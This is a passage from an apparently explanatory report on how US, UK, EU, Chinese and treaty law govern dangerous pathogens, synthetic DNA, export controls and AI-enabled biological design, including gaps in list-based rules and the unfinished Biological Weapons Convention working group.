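The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022) makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess "any biological agent, toxin, or delivery system for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life in prison. Congress passed the ban to implement the Biological Weapons Convention. The ban doesn't depend on a list of agents, so it can cover newly designed pathogens as well as known ones like anthrax.

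The ban depends on purpose, and "for use as a weapon" includes any purpose other than protection against disease, genuine research or another peaceful aim. Prosecutors must show that the accused acted knowingly and for a non-peaceful purpose, but they don't have to wait for an attack, because the law also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies. A person who used AI to design a pathogen for an attack might therefore be guilty before making anything, depending on what other steps they had taken.

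A second offence requires less proof of what a person planned to do. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances, and it carries up to ten years in prison. A scientist's best protection against this charge is good records of what an experiment is for and how much material it needs.

The law on smallpox is stricter still. Nobody may knowingly make, acquire or use the virus, even for research, without the health secretary's authority. Violations carry a minimum sentence of 25 years.

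For every other pathogen, a scientist who makes something dangerous for honest research commits no offence under the weapons ban, however careless the laboratory is, because the ban is designed to stop attacks, not to enforce safety.

### Sending material, equipment and technology abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. Exporters may need a licence for items on the Commerce Control List, depending on the item and destination. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The State Department separately controls agents developed or modified as weapons.

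Most of the biological entries come from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that align their controls so that a buyer can't just go to a less careful country. The group's decisions have no legal force in the United States until the Commerce Department writes them into its regulations. For example, the group decided in March 2022 to clarify that its controls cover any gene specific to a listed virus. *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), published in the Federal Register, added that change to US rules in January 2023.

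**Material** means the pathogens and toxins, along with certain genes and modified organisms. The entry on genetic material covers genes specific to a listed virus. For listed bacteria and fungi, it covers only genes that are a significant hazard or "could endow or enhance pathogenicity", according to UCCS's *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms* (2023), a university compliance page. MIT's *Biological Plant Pathogens Quick Guide* notes that chemically synthesised genetic elements count too.

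The export and select agent lists don't match, so checking one is not enough. African horse sickness virus left the select agent list in January 2025 but was still on the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) in March 2026. The University of Alabama's *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals* gives an opposite example, a Siberian subtype of tick-borne encephalitis virus that is a select agent but not on the Australia Group list.

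**Equipment** includes high-containment laboratories, fermenters and some DNA synthesisers. In January 2025, the department added certain flow cytometers (which measure individual cells) and certain mass spectrometers for studying proteins, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025). WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) says the department was worried about what these instruments could do when combined with AI and biological design tools. The rule is one of the few in the US that affect how people produce data for biological models. A final version cleared White House review in December 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025), so exporters should check the current text.

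**Technology** means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a design, a manual or technical advice. The department lists it separately, so a company might need a licence to email instructions even if it ships nothing. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign scientist inside the United States can also count as an export, unless the scientist is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status.

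Two exclusions take most academic information out of these rules. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, technology and software published without restrictions are generally not subject to control. Section 734.8 does the same for technology and software that result from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and intend to share. A university can lose the fundamental research exclusion if it accepts a sponsor's restrictions on publication. Neither exclusion covers physical materials, so a laboratory can publish a paper about a virus and still need a licence to export the virus to a co-author.

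### Designs, software and model weights

The export regulations have no general entry for biological AI. Suppose the influenza team wants to share its work with a laboratory abroad, and its virus is one of the bird influenza viruses on the export list. Whether the regulations restrict the transfer depends on what the team sends.

| What the team sends | Likely position under the export rules |
|---|---|
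| A sample of the virus, or DNA specific to it | Controlled material |
| A DNA synthesiser that meets the list's specifications | Controlled equipment |
| Software for such a machine that can design and build working genetic elements | Controlled software |
| A separate program that only proposes sequences | Probably not on the list |
| An unpublished design with the information needed to make the virus | Probably controlled technology, unless it comes from fundamental research |
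| A design or model that the team has already published without restrictions | Outside the rules |
| Unpublished weights of a small biological model | No entry names them, but some might count as technology |

The software entry comes from a 2021 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List*. It covers software for machines that assemble or synthesise DNA, but only if the software can build genetic elements as well as design them, which most biological design tools cannot do.

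The regulations define technology by what the information is for, and their examples include engineering designs and computer files, so it shouldn't matter whether a scientist or an AI model produced a design.

Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are harder to classify. The only export-control entry written for them, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that the department planned to rescind it formally by 30 September 2026. Even if enforced, the entry would not have covered Evo 2, which was trained with far fewer operations and has public weights.

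Weights could still count as technology if someone needs them to produce a controlled item. This would be hard to argue for a general protein model, and easier for one trained to design variants of a single listed virus. The regulations don't settle this, so a company with such a model should ask the department for a ruling before exporting it.

Unlisted items can also need a licence. Section 744.4 requires one for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that it will be used to make biological weapons. But published material isn't subject to the regulations. This creates an awkward incentive to publish, because a developer who withholds a model for safety reasons has to consider export rules that mostly don't apply to one who posts it online.

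### The proposed investment rule

Export controls don't stop an American investor from funding the same work in another country. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law in December 2025, lets the Treasury restrict some of these investments. It covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, under certain conditions, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

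Biotechnology isn't among the five sectors named in the Act, which include AI and semiconductors. The Treasury Secretary used a power to add others in a proposed rule published on 26 October 2026. The National Law Review explains that the rule would make US investors notify the Treasury of some transactions and would prohibit others. The technologies that could trigger a prohibition include:

- export-controlled agents and toxins, and novel ones "capable of similar effects";
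- sequencing technology and certain flow cytometers and mass spectrometers;
- certain computational or bioinformatics tools;
- robots and software for automated experiments, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

An American fund might therefore be unable to buy a stake in a Chinese company that makes protein-design software, although the same software might need no export licence. The rule would not regulate experiments, so it would affect a scientist with a federal grant mainly if they were also starting a company or planning a joint venture.

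The proposal's definition of prohibited technology covers more than biological weapons. It also includes the use of biological systems to make medicines, vaccines and biofuels, which, read literally, covers much of the biotechnology industry. This breadth suggests that the Treasury is at least as concerned with economic and military competition as with the risk of an engineered pathogen.

Comments are due by 7 December 2026. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for the final rule, and the existing rules apply until then. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, a Senate bill from August would add pharmaceutical and biological product development to the Act itself and extend review to drug licensing deals with certain Chinese companies.

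### Can a list of known agents cover new ones?

Like the older research policies, the select agent and export rules rely on lists, which can miss an agent designed with AI. This gap matters more under some laws than others.

| Law | A designed variant of a listed virus | A designed virus unlike any on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Covered if it counts as a modified form of the listed virus | Not covered until the government lists it |
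| Weapons ban | Covered if the purpose isn't peaceful | Covered if the purpose isn't peaceful |
| Export controls | Covered if it contains genes specific to the listed virus | Not on the list, but the rule on weapons use still applies |
| Proposed investment rule | Covered if the virus is on the relevant export list | Covered if it could have effects similar to a controlled agent's |

The gap is most serious in the select agent rules. A private company could make a dangerous new virus for peaceful research without registration, staff checks or inspections. The weapons ban wouldn't cover research with a peaceful purpose, and export controls wouldn't apply until the company sent something abroad.

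This is mostly a future problem, since Chan and colleagues found no confirmed case of a human pathogen that AI had wholly designed. Early designs are likely to resemble known viruses, as the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria did. The rules on modified agents would then apply to some of them, but don't specify how different a virus can be before it no longer counts as a modified form of the original.

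The smallpox statute has a better definition. It covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any derivative of the main smallpox virus that keeps more than 85% of the gene sequence. The first part applies regardless of the virus's sequence, and the second sets a threshold that a laboratory can check.

The clarity of lists matters even more here than in research policy, because the penalty can be prison and people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime. Officials can also enforce a list by checking it against what is in a laboratory's freezers.

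A list can also name engineered agents before they become common, as the select agent list does with the SARS hybrids. But someone has to foresee the danger, and the last round of changes took almost five years. Enforcement is also weaker outside registered laboratories. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and that unlabelled genetic material from a laboratory can easily pass for a routine sample.

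Rules based on function would cover new agents by what they do. The export entry already does this with "endow or enhance pathogenicity", but only for genes from listed organisms. The Treasury's "similar effects" is broader. Vague wording does less damage in an investment rule, since an investor who is unsure can delay the deal and ask a lawyer. But a scientist may not know what a newly designed virus does until after making and testing it, and by then would already possess it without registration.

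A sensible compromise would keep the list for criminal penalties and add a duty to report. A laboratory with good evidence that a new agent met the criteria for listing would have to secure the agent and tell CDC or APHIS. The agency could then require temporary registration while it decided whether to list the agent. The criteria already concern effects, such as how contagious an agent is and whether treatments work. The statute lets the health secretary revise the list more often than every two years, but only by regulation, so Congress would probably have to create the power to require temporary registration.

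## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and China divide the work

A British company would have to tell a regulator before making a dangerous new virus, even if the virus was on no government list, but a private American company would not. In Britain and the EU, the laws on hazardous and genetically modified microbes apply regardless of who funds the work. The United States has gone furthest in regulating synthetic DNA. It is starting to require federally funded laboratories to buy from certified suppliers, while Britain relies on voluntary guidance, the EU is debating a law and China has no compulsory national system.

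Each government has to decide who reviews risky experiments, who controls dangerous pathogens, who screens synthetic DNA and who assesses AI models. None has given all four jobs to one body.

### British laws on laboratories

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the British government's main research funder. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, summarises the laws a laboratory is most likely to need. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, has a role in the first three.

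| Law | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH) | Hazardous substances at work, including biological agents | Employers must prevent or control exposure |
| Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 | Genetic modification in laboratories | A risk assessment, notice to HSE for certain work, and containment that matches the risk |
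| Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008 | Listed animal pathogens that are not endemic in the UK | A licence, which HSE issues |
| Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 7 | Listed pathogens and toxins that terrorists could use | Security controls on the sites that keep them |
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Any agent or toxin of a type and quantity with no peaceful justification | Nobody may develop, produce, acquire or keep it |

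The first two laws matter most for organisms designed with AI, because they don't depend only on a list. COSHH covers any microbe that may endanger human health, modified or not. Under the contained-use rules, a laboratory places its work in one of four risk classes, and for the two highest it must wait for HSE's consent. So if the team designing future versions of an influenza virus worked in Britain, it would have to involve HSE before making a dangerous one, even if that version was new. The same would apply to a company with no public funding.

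But these are safety laws. HSE mainly considers whether the laboratory can protect its staff, the public and the environment, so a hazardous experiment can be lawful if the containment is good. The US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research applies however good the containment is, but unlike these laws, it doesn't cover privately funded work.

Part 7 of the 2001 Act sets security rules that resemble the American select agent rules and share their gap for new agents. A site must notify the Home Office, the interior ministry, before it keeps a listed pathogen or toxin. The police can then ask who has access and require better security, and ministers can bar a particular person. According to the UK government's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the Home Office is working on stronger security for pathogens and toxins and will draw on an exercise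 in which testers look for weaknesses.

### A funding policy that covers work on a computer

British law itself rarely requires anyone to consider whether somebody could misuse a result, and that job falls mostly to funders. Wherever the research it funds takes place, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) applies its policy to any work that is meant to be beneficial but that people might use to cause harm, or that might cause harm through an accidental release.

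The policy's examples include purely computational work, such as using AI in research relevant to pathogens or toxins, redesigning the genetic features that make a pathogen cause disease, and sharing data about sequences of concern. The policy also mentions giving people unrestricted access to predictive tools that might enable risky research, which could apply to a team that posts a biological design tool online. The computer-only clause in the US policy leaves most of this work unrestricted.

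A British applicant goes through roughly these steps:

1. While planning the project, the researchers look for a safer way to answer the question and weigh benefits against risks. The benefits must "significantly outweigh" the risks.
2. They describe any risk of misuse or accident in the grant application.
3. Expert reviewers consider whether the work is justified and whether the team has overlooked an alternative.
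4. UKRI may ask for more expert advice, require a formal risk assessment, or make the money depend on approval by a local safety committee.
5. After the work starts, the team reviews its risk assessment regularly and tells UKRI if the risk increases significantly.

For step 1, UKRI gives the example of using a pseudovirus, or a virus that can replicate only in the laboratory, to study how a virus enters cells.

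The process is far less rigid than the American one. It has no list of prohibited outcomes, no national review panel and no 24-hour deadline for reporting. UKRI encourages teams to seek independent advice on managing the risk but doesn't generally require it. It also promises that declaring a risk will not prejudice the funding decision. This probably makes applicants more honest than in the United States, where an investigator who answers "yes" may be ending the project. But the process relies heavily on applicants and reviewers noticing the danger, and reviewers who are experts on proteins may know very little about how someone could misuse a design.

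Like other funding conditions, the policy doesn't cover a company that designs pathogens with its own money, and the safety laws generally don't apply until the company makes something. Other funders set their own terms, including Wellcome, a large medical charity, which has a policy on research misuse.

### DNA screening in Britain is still voluntary

The British government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The voluntary guidance sets baseline expectations for the people who supply, use and transfer synthetic DNA and RNA, and it also applies to benchtop synthesisers. In explaining this approach, the government said that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk".

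The UK government has since become more concerned. The July 2026 progress report describes "significant biological security risks" from advances in AI, DNA synthesis and laboratory automation, and acknowledges that policy is not keeping pace. The government has surveyed how widely people use the screening guidance, and planned to decide within 12 months whether to put it on a statutory footing. It also planned to look at options for a law on the risks of AI-enabled biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

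That phrase commits ministers to very little. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the government's legislative programme for the year, set out in May, had no single bill on AI or technology. The government's website now labels the July report as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so the report sets out a former administration's ambitions.

In August, the Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation, and that one option was to amend existing laws to introduce gene synthesis screening. Companies would have to verify that their customers were legitimate and report warning signs to the authorities. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the government said officially only that it was weighing what more might be needed. Suppliers in Britain have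 no legal duty to screen yet, but they have reason to prepare for one.

Supporters of a law also have an economic argument. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated in December 2025 that every £1 spent on screening would avert £3.50 in losses, according to ChinaTalk. When asked about the study in the House of Lords, the science minister Lord Vallance said the think tank had been invited to present it to officials and advisers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how many attacks screening would prevent. Nobody knows either number well, so the study is stronger evidence that screening is cheap than that it returns exactly £3.50 for every £1.

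The UK government has also published guidance on safeguards for organisations that hold large amounts of British genomic data, and will consider making the guidance compulsory too. According to The Straits Times, ministers are also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large genome datasets.

### Testing AI models in Britain

No British law requires an AI developer to assess biological risk. UK AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. King's College London cites this "standing capacity" to test for chemical and biological misuse as one sign that the government is putting its biological security strategy into practice.

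In October 2026 the government announced another body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will not regulate or license anything. It will be an independent non-profit that works with three government agencies, responsible for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science.

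The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. The lab has good reason to want the best models for its work on defences, but two-thirds of its announced support could come from companies whose products create some of the risk, mostly as access to those products. Its work is therefore no substitute for an outside assessment of the models, and ministers should be careful not to treat it as one.

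### What the EU's Biotech Act would change

The EU leaves most laboratory oversight to its members. Two EU directives set minimum rules, one on protecting workers from biological agents and the other on the contained use of genetically modified microbes. Each country puts the directives into national law and inspects its own laboratories. The British rules are similar because Britain adopted them while it was a member.

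The EU doesn't yet require suppliers to screen DNA orders. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed on 16 December 2025, would require this. The Commission argues that "divergent or absent national rules" raise companies' costs, make competition unfair and weaken prevention. American suppliers make a similar complaint about competitors that skip screening.

The proposal is a regulation, so once adopted it would apply directly in every member state. A legislative summary from BILL describes the main biosecurity duties as screening and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern". The Commission gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example. An opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), which advises EU lawmakers, says the proposal's first annex lists sensitive technologies as well as synthetic sequences. The duties may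 therefore cover some equipment in addition to DNA.

Which suppliers the proposal would cover is less certain. Most of it concerns health biotechnology, which the European Commission defines broadly enough to include veterinary medicine, plant health and the research behind products. It would probably cover a company that sells DNA to university biologists, but may not cover one that sells only to makers of industrial enzymes. National authorities would probably do most of the enforcement, as they do for many EU rules on products, so a careless supplier might seek out the country with the fewest inspectors.

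The EESC wants to go further and license customers. It recommends procedures like those for drug precursors, the chemicals that criminals can use to make illegal drugs. Officials would decide which end users may receive products of concern. Suppliers could then check a licence instead of judging a customer's explanation of an experiment, which would especially help small companies. They would still have to check the sequence, because even a legitimate, licensed laboratory can make a bad decision or employ a malicious person.

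RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares lawmakers' three broad choices: voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and procurement, or a compulsory EU-wide regulation. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the United States is introducing a version of the funding and procurement conditions. The Commission has proposed a compulsory regulation, which is the only one of the three that would bind a supplier whose customers are all private.

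Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on the proposal as equals and must both agree before it becomes law, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. The proposal is a regulation containing the screening rules. It came with a separate directive on modified microbes and the processing of organs, and headlines about "the Biotech Act" can easily confuse the two. On 16 June 2026, health ministers adopted a position on the directive but held only a first debate on the regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Parliament had not yet set its position even on the directive, as The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* (2026) reported.

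Biosecurity is also a small part of a law meant mainly to help industry. In its background note for the June debate, *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), the Council of the EU asked ministers how to boost health biotechnology. The screening rules might benefit from being attached to measures that governments want, but they might also get little scrutiny. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that documents on the impact of its measures would follow in the coming months, well after the proposal.

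The Commission planned a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology, for later in 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If the first act leaves out industrial suppliers, the second would be an obvious place to include them.

### EU export controls, and what member states decide

The EU already has a binding law on exports of dual-use items, Regulation 2021/821. Its control list includes pathogens, toxins, some genetic material and some laboratory equipment, and largely follows the Australia Group's lists. Exporters need a licence to send these outside the EU, but most transfers between member states don't require one. The regulation also covers technology sent electronically. Like US export controls, it generally excludes basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

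The whole EU shares the list, but national authorities issue the licences and each country sets its own penalties. Two companies asking the same question about an unpublished virus design could therefore get different answers in Paris and Warsaw. Countries can also add their own controls for public security reasons.

Member states also decide how to protect dangerous pathogens from theft, because the EU has no common equivalent of the American select agent program. Denmark requires a security licence for certain agents and related equipment. Germany's infectious disease law requires a permit for work with pathogens.

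Review for misuse is similarly divided. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, must assess the ethical and security risks of their projects, including misuse. National funders have their own procedures. In the UK, UKRI cites the Commission's guidance on misuse to define research misuse. But a privately funded project that satisfies the safety inspectors may never be reviewed for misuse.

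### China's biosecurity and AI rules

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers infectious disease, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, genetic resources and biological weapons in one statute. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must get approval or file a record with the authorities. A foreign university that wants to do such research in China therefore needs a Chinese partner that takes legal responsibility for it.

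Separate Chinese regulations on pathogen laboratories, first issued in 2004 and amended several times, sort pathogens into four categories. The two most dangerous categories should generally be handled in laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels. These laboratories need approval from health or agriculture officials for particular experiments as well as for the building. This gives the Chinese state a more direct role in approving experiments than the American government has with private laboratories.

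For synthetic DNA, however, China has no compulsory national screening, according to ChinaTalk. Parts of the Biosecurity Law could plausibly be read as calling for it, but suppliers currently decide for themselves whether to screen. Two large Chinese-linked companies, BGI Bio-Solutions and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, but that figure counts companies, so China's share of the DNA produced could be much higher or lower. It also estimates that firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining firms are in China, which would be the most important thing to know.

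ChinaTalk argues that compulsory screening would suit China. The hardest part of screening is verifying customers, and the Chinese state already runs something close to identity checks on most of the population. That should help with domestic orders, but much less with foreign ones. The government also has a strong interest in preventing another pandemic from starting in China.

China's rules for AI models combine advice with some binding duties. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework lists the loss of control over knowledge of biological weapons as a risk. The second version grades risks from low to extremely serious, based on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. The grades could help a company decide which models to test more carefully, but the framework is not a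 law and carries no penalty.

Developers of many public generative AI services must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This process focuses more on what content a service may show the public than on whether the service can help someone make a pathogen.

Ethical review could address biological risk more directly. Under general rules that took effect in December 2023, institutions send sensitive research to an ethics committee. Some kinds also need a second review by outside experts, including the synthesis of new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment. The 2026 measures on AI apply ethical review to AI research. A draft from August 2025 emphasised fairness, transparency and human control. These topics suit AI in general, but a committee could examine all of them and still miss the danger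 in a virus-design model unless one of its members understood virology.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials enforce any of this. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models score about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biological ability but have much less effective safeguards. This suggests that the AI framework has not yet led Chinese developers to match Western safeguards, though it doesn't show that officials fail to inspect laboratories.

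### The four questions side by side

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews risky experiments? | HSE for safety, whoever pays; UKRI for misuse, if it pays | National authorities for safety; funders for misuse | Health or agriculture officials for the most dangerous pathogens; ethics committees | Institutions, funders and a federal panel, mainly for federally funded work |
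| Who controls dangerous pathogens? | HSE, the Home Office and the police | National authorities | Health and agriculture officials | CDC and APHIS, for select agents |
| Who screens synthetic DNA? | Suppliers, voluntarily; ministers have considered a law | Suppliers, mostly voluntarily; the Biotech Act would make it compulsory | Suppliers, voluntarily | Certified suppliers for federally funded customers, fully from October 2027; others voluntarily |
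| Who assesses AI models? | UK AISI, by agreement | Developers of the most advanced general models, supervised by the Commission | Developers, with a binding security assessment for many public services | Developers, under state laws; CAISI, by agreement |

### Which differences matter to a project that crosses borders

Suppose the influenza team is a partnership between an American university with federal funding and a British one with a UKRI grant. Each partner may have to follow more than one set of rules, because some rules depend on who funds the work and others on where the laboratory is.

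The British partner has to consider misuse before it trains a model or designs a virus, while the American restrictions mostly begin with a plan to make the virus. A single joint review at the earlier stage makes sense, because otherwise the American partner could publish a design that UKRI would have wanted to discuss.

The partners also can't choose the more lenient country for the experiment. UKRI requires projects abroad to meet both British standards and local rules, and to follow the stricter where they differ. If the American grant pays for work in Britain, the US policy applies there too. So an experiment that HSE would allow could still be ineligible for the grant if it counts as DGOF research.

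The rules a laboratory must follow when buying synthetic DNA depend more on who funds it than on where it is. A British laboratory that receives part of the American grant will have to buy from certified suppliers, although British law doesn't require this. A neighbouring laboratory without American money can use any supplier. European and Chinese suppliers will have to meet the American standard to sell to the first laboratory. Hopkins recommends aligning the American rules with international ISO standards, which would spare suppliers from running several systems.

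A Chinese partner creates the most serious difficulty. UKRI permits international projects that meet its security requirements, and Chinese law permits some foreign collaboration, but the US funding ban on entities of concern would cover the Chinese team's work. Having the British university pay for that work probably wouldn't avoid the ban if all three teams were working on the same project. The American partner should ask its funder before anyone signs an agreement, because the funder may accept a separately funded Chinese study but withdraw the American university's grant over a shared one.

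Approval for the experiment also doesn't cover shipping. A British team that has HSE's consent to make a virus may still need an export licence to send a sample to a co-author in Boston, and the co-author may need an American registration to receive it. A team that expects to exchange materials should apply for these permissions at the start, because the licence may take months.

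## What treaties and international bodies can require

Treaties bind governments, so a laboratory rarely has to comply with one directly. Instead, it has to follow any laws its country passed to implement the treaty. International rules still matter for AI-enabled biology because people can send a design abroad in seconds and make it wherever the law is weakest.

| Instrument | What it is | Does it bind states? | Does it bind companies and laboratories? |
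|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty, in force since 1975 | Yes, those that have joined | Only through national law |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | UN decision of 2004 | Yes, all UN members | Only through national law |
| World Health Organization framework | Guidance of 2022 | No | Only if a funder, employer or law adopts it |
| ISO 20688-2 | Technical standard of 2024 | No | Only if a contract or law requires it |
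| IBBIS screening tools | Free software and advice | No | No |
| Network of government AI institutes | Cooperation on testing | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientific review | No | No |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Statements by scientists | No | No |
| US-China AI dialogue | Talks between governments | Not unless they agree to commitments | No |

### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

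The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction worldwide, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). Prior (2026) reports in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that it binds 189 countries. Israel is one of the few countries that have neither signed nor joined it.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bars member states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that they can't justify by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease. It also bars them from having weapons or equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

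Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has no list of agents, and neither does the American criminal ban that implements it. The article covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes those designed by an AI model. A government can justify making a small amount of a new virus to test a vaccine, but not to load into a missile.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention is less clear about work on a computer than about physical agents and toxins. It doesn't mention research, and a file containing a genetic sequence is not itself an agent or a toxin. A state that used AI to design pathogens for a weapons programme would probably be in breach, because design is part of developing a weapon. But a defence laboratory might hold identical files for vaccine work, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a laboratory has.

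Article IV requires each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory. The American ban and Britain's 1974 Act both do this. The treaty doesn't specify penalties, laboratory licences or checks on DNA orders, so two countries can have very different laws and both claim to comply. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) keeps a public database of national measures, which is a good starting point for a team with a partner in an unfamiliar country.

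### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The treaty banning chemical weapons has an international organisation with roughly 500 staff, including inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of four people, who organise meetings and help states with paperwork. The convention's parties promise to send one another yearly reports on matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many send none, and nobody checks the reports that are sent.

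The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying that its members comply. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a binding protocol that would have required declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the text in 2001, arguing that it would not catch countries that cheated and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

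The American objection had some merit. A factory can grow bacteria for weapons with much the same equipment it would use for vaccines, and it can clean its tanks before inspectors arrive. AI makes inspection harder because design work on a computer leaves even less to find.

A state that suspects another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention can ask it for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three countries voted against it and ten abstained. Any permanent member could have vetoed the investigation even if a majority had supported it.

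The UN Secretary-General can also investigate reports of the use of biological weapons. This mechanism would not cover a secret laboratory whose weapons nobody had yet used. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of the mechanism's rules, which date from 1989, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report from Russian state media. Investigators could well need newer methods for an engineered agent, but reopening the rules would let states try to make investigations harder to start.

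### The working group's unfinished report

In 2022 the treaty's parties set up a working group to strengthen it, including by developing verification measures. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. It failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and again in February 2026.

The BWC Working Group's latest session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, also ended with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By then delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, but they are further from a deal than that figure suggests because each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole document. On the first day, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private talks.

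The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Its report should then go to the treaty's next review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, expected agreement in December but warned that without it "the whole process risks imploding".

#### The proposed science mechanism

The part of the draft most relevant to AI is a permanent mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The group's chair opened the August session by pointing to reports of viruses designed with AI and said that governance could fall behind. In the UNIDIR article *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) also argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks.

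Under the draft, a Review Group would report to states every year and give each review conference a compilation covering five years. The draft also provides for a Reporting Committee and temporary working groups, one of which could presumably study biological design tools. Experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, had asked for a similar dedicated body to give "continuous, independent expert input".

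Annual reports would be an improvement, since review conferences normally meet every five years and AI models change every few months. However, delegates have not settled whether the mechanism would have to decide by consensus. If it did, a single government might be able to block appointments or findings. Delegates also disagreed about what should happen to experts who hide a conflict of interest. This matters for AI because many of the best-informed people work for the companies whose products the experts would assess.

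The mechanism would advise states but have no power over laboratories or AI developers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that new bodies will matter only if states have the money, expertise and political support to use them. In August, some delegations had one person to follow several negotiations at once. The BWC Working Group's earlier *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have raised the support unit's staff from four to seven.

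#### Verification and trade

The main proposal on verification is to create another working group. Under the 2025 draft, the group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and ways to investigate allegations. It would normally report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The chair has suggested that the 2027 conference might put some of the current group's decisions into effect immediately, but inspections are probably many years away. The United States has also questioned references to "legally binding" measures.

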